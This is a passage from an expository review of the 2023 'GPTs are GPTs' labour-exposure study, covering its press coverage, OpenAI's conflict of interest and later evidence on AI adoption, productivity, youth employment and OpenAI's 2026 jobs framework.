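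The further inventions economists have in mind include new business procedures as well as software. Firms discover these procedures slowly and at considerable cost, and a rater looking at one task at a time cannot see them. Rock made much the same point to Knowledge at Wharton, mentioning new training and organisational designs, and expected the effect on the labour market to "take a while" for this reason.

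The premise was probably right. The better evidence for it is a handful of products that people had built and sold, such as Casetext's legal research tools and GitHub Copilot, which the paper mentions in passing. The authors' confidence varied. Their 2023 abstract says that language models "exhibit traits of general-purpose technologies", while the introduction says that the findings imply they are such technologies. The *Science* abstract uses the phrase "key characteristics".

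### How the press read "exposed"

OpenAI put the paper on its website on 17 March 2023, three days after it released GPT-4, and news outlets were reporting the figures within a week. Many reports presented exposure as a risk to jobs. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, listed the jobs "most at risk". Techzine used the same phrase in its headline, *The jobs most at risk to generative AI like ChatGPT*, although the article said that nearly 20% of the workforce could benefit. Vice wrote that OpenAI was betting that most workers would have part of their jobs automated, and Fortune (2023) wrote that the research seemed to validate workers' fears.

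Felten and colleagues were also misread. They had chosen the word "exposure" because it left open whether AI would help workers or replace them. They used telemarketers as an example: a model could feed a telemarketer good replies during a call, or a bot could make the call instead. A separate article in Fortune (2023) nevertheless named telemarketers among the jobs "most in danger".

Some reporters were more careful. In a Euronews article, *OpenAI says 80% of workers could see their jobs impacted by AI*, Hurst (2023) gave the definition of exposure, listed the main limitations and said that the paper was not a prediction. But the article put writers and authors at 100% in one list and 82.5% in the next without explaining that the first figure was zeta and the second beta. Vice mistook the occupations whose exposure scores varied most, such as graphic designers, for the ones least likely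 to feel an impact.

The same thing happened in 2024. Tech Brew described the leading groups as "most exposed to risks of future job loss", but also quoted the authors' view that nobody can tell in advance whether language models will augment or automate a job. heise online described the 18.5% of workers above the 50% mark as facing an "LLM takeover rate" of 50%.

The authors disagreed with such readings. Rock called much of the coverage of language models and labour "alarmist" and said that job losses should not be "our operating model". In *Predicting AI's Impact on Work*, a post for GovAI, Manning argued that exposure estimates are not usually based on observing people use AI, and that they leave out barriers to adoption and changes in demand for what workers produce.

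Still, the press had some basis for connecting the paper with job loss. "GPTs are GPTs" mentions "potential economic disruption" and describes a possible path in which AI first assists workers, then makes their jobs more precarious, as when writers become freelancers, and finally automates the work. The August version of the abstract says that Eloundou and colleagues make no predictions about when models will develop or spread, but the version they first posted did not include that sentence. Simon Johnson, an economist at MIT, gave Quartz a reading closer to the evidence. He said that AI might displace many white-collar workers and might also create new jobs, and that much would depend on who could adapt quickly enough.

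### A company rating its own product

Vice also objected that the research came from OpenAI, which, as a company selling AI models, had "a high incentive to portray its tools as disrupting industries". Gizmodo pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chaired OpenResearch, Manning's other affiliation. Of the three institutions on the title page, only the University of Pennsylvania was clearly independent of OpenAI.

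The authors had taken some precautions. They published the full rubric with worked examples, used human labels for their main results, and included an academic who had built a similar measure before joining them. They also thanked outside economists, including Erik Brynjolfsson and Carl Frey, for comments. The rubric was the most valuable safeguard because it let people with no stake in OpenAI repeat the exercise, as several groups later did. The human labels were a weaker safeguard because they came from the authors themselves and contractors who already worked for the company.

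If commercial interest affected the scores, it would probably show up in E2, the label for products that OpenAI's customers might build. GPT-4 did apply that label more often than the human annotators. Their average alphas were almost the same, but the average zeta across occupations was 0.55 for GPT-4 and 0.46 for the humans. The headline figures use the lower human labels, and the newer, openly available models that Mouchel and colleagues tested did not give consistently lower scores than GPT-4. So there is little sign that the authors inflated exposure overall. But the decision to weight future software so heavily is harder to separate from OpenAI's view of its own prospects.

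OpenAI's economic research attracted a different complaint in late 2025, when WIRED reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, had left that September over limits on what the team could publish. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which drew on WIRED's sources, Cunningham's farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one colleague had also left. DigiconAsia's *Economist's real reason for resignation from big tech AI firm revealed* (2025) attributes the account to four sources and internal documents.

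Tom Cunningham's staff page at METR, the AI evaluation organisation where Cunningham now works, confirms the earlier post at OpenAI but gives no reason for leaving, so the account of the motive comes from WIRED's sources. OpenAI describes its economics programme as offering "support for independent inquiry", on a page that does not address the dispute. Cunningham reportedly complained that the company had become reluctant to publish bad news, which is nearly the reverse of Vice's suspicion in 2023 that OpenAI was exaggerating disruption to advertise its models. The complaint concerned the later team, and neither eWeek nor DigiconAsia links it to the 2023 paper.

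## Whether exposure predicts what happens to workers

A high exposure score means that a language model could speed up much of an occupation's work. To conclude that workers in that occupation will be worse off, one must also assume three things: that they or their employers use AI for the exposed tasks, that the time saved reduces demand for labour, and that workers who lose their jobs cannot find comparable ones. Since 2023, researchers have gathered evidence on all three, often using the 2023 scores.

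### Who uses AI for exposed tasks

Exposure moderately predicts who uses AI at work. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a national sample of US workers four times between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important activities O\*NET lists for their occupation, and asked which they did regularly and which they used generative AI for. They compared the answers with several exposure scores, including those from "GPTs are GPTs". Depending on the score, exposure explained 5% to 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, and 7% to 44% across tasks.

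Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than their exposure would suggest. Bick and colleagues think that modest technical skills and rules on privacy or compliance may hold them back. Workers in occupations with a lot of autonomy used AI more than their exposure predicted. Much of the remaining variation is between people who do the same work, so no occupational score can capture it. In most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers used generative AI.

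Employers account for some of these differences. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations in late 2024. About 40% had used an AI chatbot for work even where the employer neither encouraged it nor provided tools or training. Where the employer did all three, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily. Employers that encourage chatbot use may also attract workers who are keener to use them, so the gap probably overstates the effect of encouragement.

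Another approach adds actual use to the score. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, weighted the 2023 ratings by how often conversations with the company's model, Claude, concerned each occupation's work. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that the combined score predicts the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections, whereas the 2023 ratings alone do not. But those projections are forecasts, so agreement with them does not show that anyone has lost a job.

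Claude's users are also unlike the workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations but only 3.4% of US employment. In Yin and Ogut's analysis, a one-standard-deviation rise in the combined score was associated with projected employment growth that was 0.70 percentage points lower. When they reweighted the score to match the workforce, the difference shrank to 0.38 percentage points.

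Bick and colleagues also found that the software that sorts chat logs into tasks usually has no information about the user's occupation. It files more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations employing 2.4% of workers. Most people who edit at work do so as part of another task, such as preparing a report or drafting a contract. Surveys of workers therefore measure adoption across occupations better, though on a smaller scale.

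### From exposed tasks to a productivity gain

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used the 2023 scores to estimate how much AI would raise the productivity of the whole US economy. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) relies on a standard result called Hulten's theorem. The theorem implies that the gain in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) roughly equals the share of the economy's work that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on that work.

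Acemoglu put the exposed share of tasks at 19.9%. An earlier study of computer vision had found that it would pay firms to automate only 23% of the work exposed to that technology. Applying this fraction to language models leaves 4.6% of tasks. Experiments with language models suggested an average saving of 27% in labour costs, which comes to about 14.4% of total costs because labour accounts for only a little over half of them. The estimate is then

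0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or a gain of about 0.66% over ten years, less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered it to 0.53%, on the grounds that the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and that harder ones would yield less.

The 23% does more than the exposure scores to make the result small. If every exposed task were worth automating, the same calculation would give about 2.9%. The 23% is also the weakest input, because a computer vision system often has to be built for one job, while a single language model can help with many. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) agree that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far, but think large and persistent effects are likely.

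### Demand for labour

Higher productivity can lead to more jobs or fewer, depending on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed to provide a service by 10%, and the price also falls by 10%. Employment then rises by 3.5% if customers buy 15% more (0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035), but falls by about 7% if they buy only 3% more.

The clearest signs of falling demand so far are among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It reported in November 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed, after controlling for shocks to individual firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated the estimate to 19% in August 2026.

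The two figures, 16% and 19%, are not directly comparable. For the update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees, and sorted occupations into five groups by GPT-4's version of beta. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). By this simpler measure the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by more than the original two figures suggest.

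Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, and base pay has changed little.

Some evidence suggests that AI contributed to the gap, which kept widening long after interest rates peaked and remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or account for remote work. Young workers' employment also fell most in occupations where people use Claude mainly to automate tasks, and fell less consistently or not at all where they use it mainly for assistance. However, this comparison depends on the chat logs that Bick and colleagues criticise.

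Other results weaken the case:

- Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 to 9 percentage points. This is hard to interpret, because AI may affect graduates precisely by doing what they learned in formal education.
- Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and began to fall back before ChatGPT existed. Of the 30-point relative fall since mid-2020, about 13 points only undid that boom.
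- In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points, and the margin of error included zero. The comparable figure in the ADP records was 13.2.

The survey comparison matters most for judging whether the 19% figure holds nationally, because ADP's clients are larger than typical firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

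Humlum and Vestergaard could test more directly whether AI was the cause, because they knew which workplaces had adopted it. They used the 2023 scores only to help choose occupations, requiring each to have at least one task labelled E1. They then linked their survey to official records of pay and hours. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not cut jobs or junior hiring relative to others. Workers who used chatbots had about the same pay and hours as similar workers who did not, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Among users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

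This is strong evidence against the simplest account, in which a firm buys AI and stops hiring juniors. But the records end in December 2024, before the more capable AI agents of 2025 and 2026 had spread. Comparing adopters with non-adopters also misses anything that affects both groups. For example, if firms of every kind hire less because they expect AI to improve, the two groups will look alike.

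Carollo and colleagues call the effects on the US labour market so far "small and somewhat mixed". They see some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the change to come later. Some estimates are much larger. Lund and colleagues report that Dominski and Lee's 2025 study found a 10-point rise in exposure to be associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. That is hard to reconcile with the ADP records, in which employment in the most exposed occupations grew.

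### Which tasks AI takes over

These results may be mixed partly because exposure scores count tasks without distinguishing hard ones from easy ones. A translator's job comes to need more expertise if AI handles the routine letters and leaves the difficult contracts, but less if AI handles the contracts and leaves the translator to check the formatting. The job could have the same beta in both cases.

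Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey examined this distinction in a study that King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) summarises. They analysed hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries from before and after ChatGPT's release, using beta as their main measure of exposure. Advertisements for highly exposed occupations fell by 6.1% on average. But according to Lund and colleagues, exposure predicted job losses and stagnant wages only where automation lowered the expertise a job requires, not where automation raised it.

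The finding about wages fits economic theory better than the one about jobs. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) describe what should happen when an occupation loses a quarter of its tasks. If the automated tasks are those that need more expertise, more people can do the remaining work, so wages stagnate or fall but employment rises. If they are those that need less expertise, wages rise and employment stagnates or falls. Klein Teeselink and Carey found both stagnant wages and job losses. Employers may have cut jobs quickly while new workers took longer to move in, or demand for the cheaper work may not have grown enough. In either case, the number of exposed tasks alone would not have been enough to identify which workers fared badly.

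### How well workers could adapt

Highly exposed workers are, on average, relatively well placed to cope with losing a job. In 2026, Manning and several co-authors combined exposure scores with an index of adaptive capacity, which covers savings, transferable skills, age and the ability to move elsewhere. Lund and colleagues report that exposure and adaptive capacity were positively correlated, which is to be expected because exposure rises with pay and education. Manning and co-authors also found groups of workers, in particular occupations and regions, with high exposure and little capacity to adapt.

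The index is less informative about people who have not yet started a career. The gap in the ADP records comes from young people whom firms did not hire, and who have no experience in the occupation to use elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that among occupations with few graduates, employment in the more and less exposed ones diverged for workers up to age 30. Experience may therefore protect people without degrees less than it protects graduates.

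Evidence from Denmark about moving between jobs is somewhat encouraging. Chatbot users were more likely than similar non-users to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. They often moved into IT support or office work, which do not require formal credentials. But these workers already had jobs and presumably chose to move, so their success is weak evidence of how someone would fare after losing a job to AI.

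### OpenAI's jobs framework

In its jobs framework of April 2026, OpenAI asks three questions about each occupation, and exposure answers only the first:

- Could AI do much of the work?
- Does the job still need a person to carry it out, oversee it or answer for it?
- If AI brings the price down, will customers buy enough extra to make up for the labour saved?

The answers sort occupations into four categories. Jobs at high automation risk are exposed, do not depend on a person and are unlikely to see enough new demand. Jobs that will reorganise still need people, but perhaps fewer of them. In jobs that grow with AI, lower prices should bring in enough customers to support employment. The rest face less immediate change, mostly because their main tasks are physical.

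The full report, *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), also compares each category's exposure with actual ChatGPT use in the second half of 2025.

| Category | Share of jobs | Examples | Task time exposed | Task time exposed and in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders | 90.0% | 23.8% |
| Will reorganise | 24% | Lawyers, accountants, teachers | 67.1% | 14.9% |
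| Grow with AI | 12% | Tutors, mental-health counsellors, financial advisers | 72.4% | 22.7% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | Electricians, plumbers, roofers | 27.4% | 6.4% |

The usage figures are weaker support for the framework than they look. Richmond treats them as support because ChatGPT use is about three times as high in the jobs most at risk as in those facing less immediate pressure. But only exposed tasks can count as in use, so categories with more exposure will tend to show more use. Dividing the last column by the one before it shows that people use ChatGPT for 26% of exposed task time in the high-risk jobs, 31% in the growing ones, 22% in those that will reorganise and 23% in the rest. Use on exposed tasks therefore does little to distinguish jobs that OpenAI expects to shrink from those it expects to grow.

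The other two questions depend on the judgement of a language model. Richmond asked GPT-5.4 whether each occupation needs a person, and also used OpenAI's models to estimate how much more people would buy if the price fell by 10%. Richmond calls the demand estimates "structured approximations" and acknowledges that demand is the least directly observed part of the framework. The classification can also look arbitrary. OpenAI's summary gives software developers as an example of a job that will reorganise, although Richmond ranks demand for their work among the most responsive to price, which seems to point towards growth.

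OpenAI states that the categories are not forecasts of job losses, and recent unemployment figures support that caution. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, the unemployment rate rose by 0.3 percentage points among workers in the high-risk jobs and by 0.6 points among those in jobs facing less immediate change. But Richmond assigned unemployed people to the last occupation they had held. Graduates who have never held a job can't be assigned to one this way, so these figures would largely miss the fall in hiring in the ADP records.

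### The scores in policy work

Lund and colleagues, at the research group Cohere Labs, argue that many other policy analyses have been less careful. Analysts use the 2023 scores without their caveats to judge which workers to protect, which regions are at risk and how labour markets will adjust, although the scores were not designed to answer these questions on their own. The scores also reach policy indirectly. Lund and colleagues cite a 2026 study of career pathways that depends on them only through the work of Manning and co-authors and of Massenkoff and McCrory. A reader of such a study could easily miss that its conclusions depend partly on ratings of a model from three years earlier.

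The criticism applies less to research that uses the scores to choose what to study and then measures outcomes separately, as Humlum and Vestergaard did. It is more serious when scores are used to decide who should get help. Lund and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence, and cite a 2025 study by Morgan Frank and co-authors in which no single exposure score predicted unemployment risk well. A weighted combination of five scores explained 29.8% of the variation between occupations. Lund and colleagues also suggest that governments agree in advance which changes in the labour market would trigger which responses, so that support for workers does not depend on an accurate forecast.

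Richmond warns at length against reading exposure as a forecast, and writes that AI capabilities have "dramatically accelerated" since the 2023 paper. The framework still takes its exposure figures from that paper, and better caveats would not update them.
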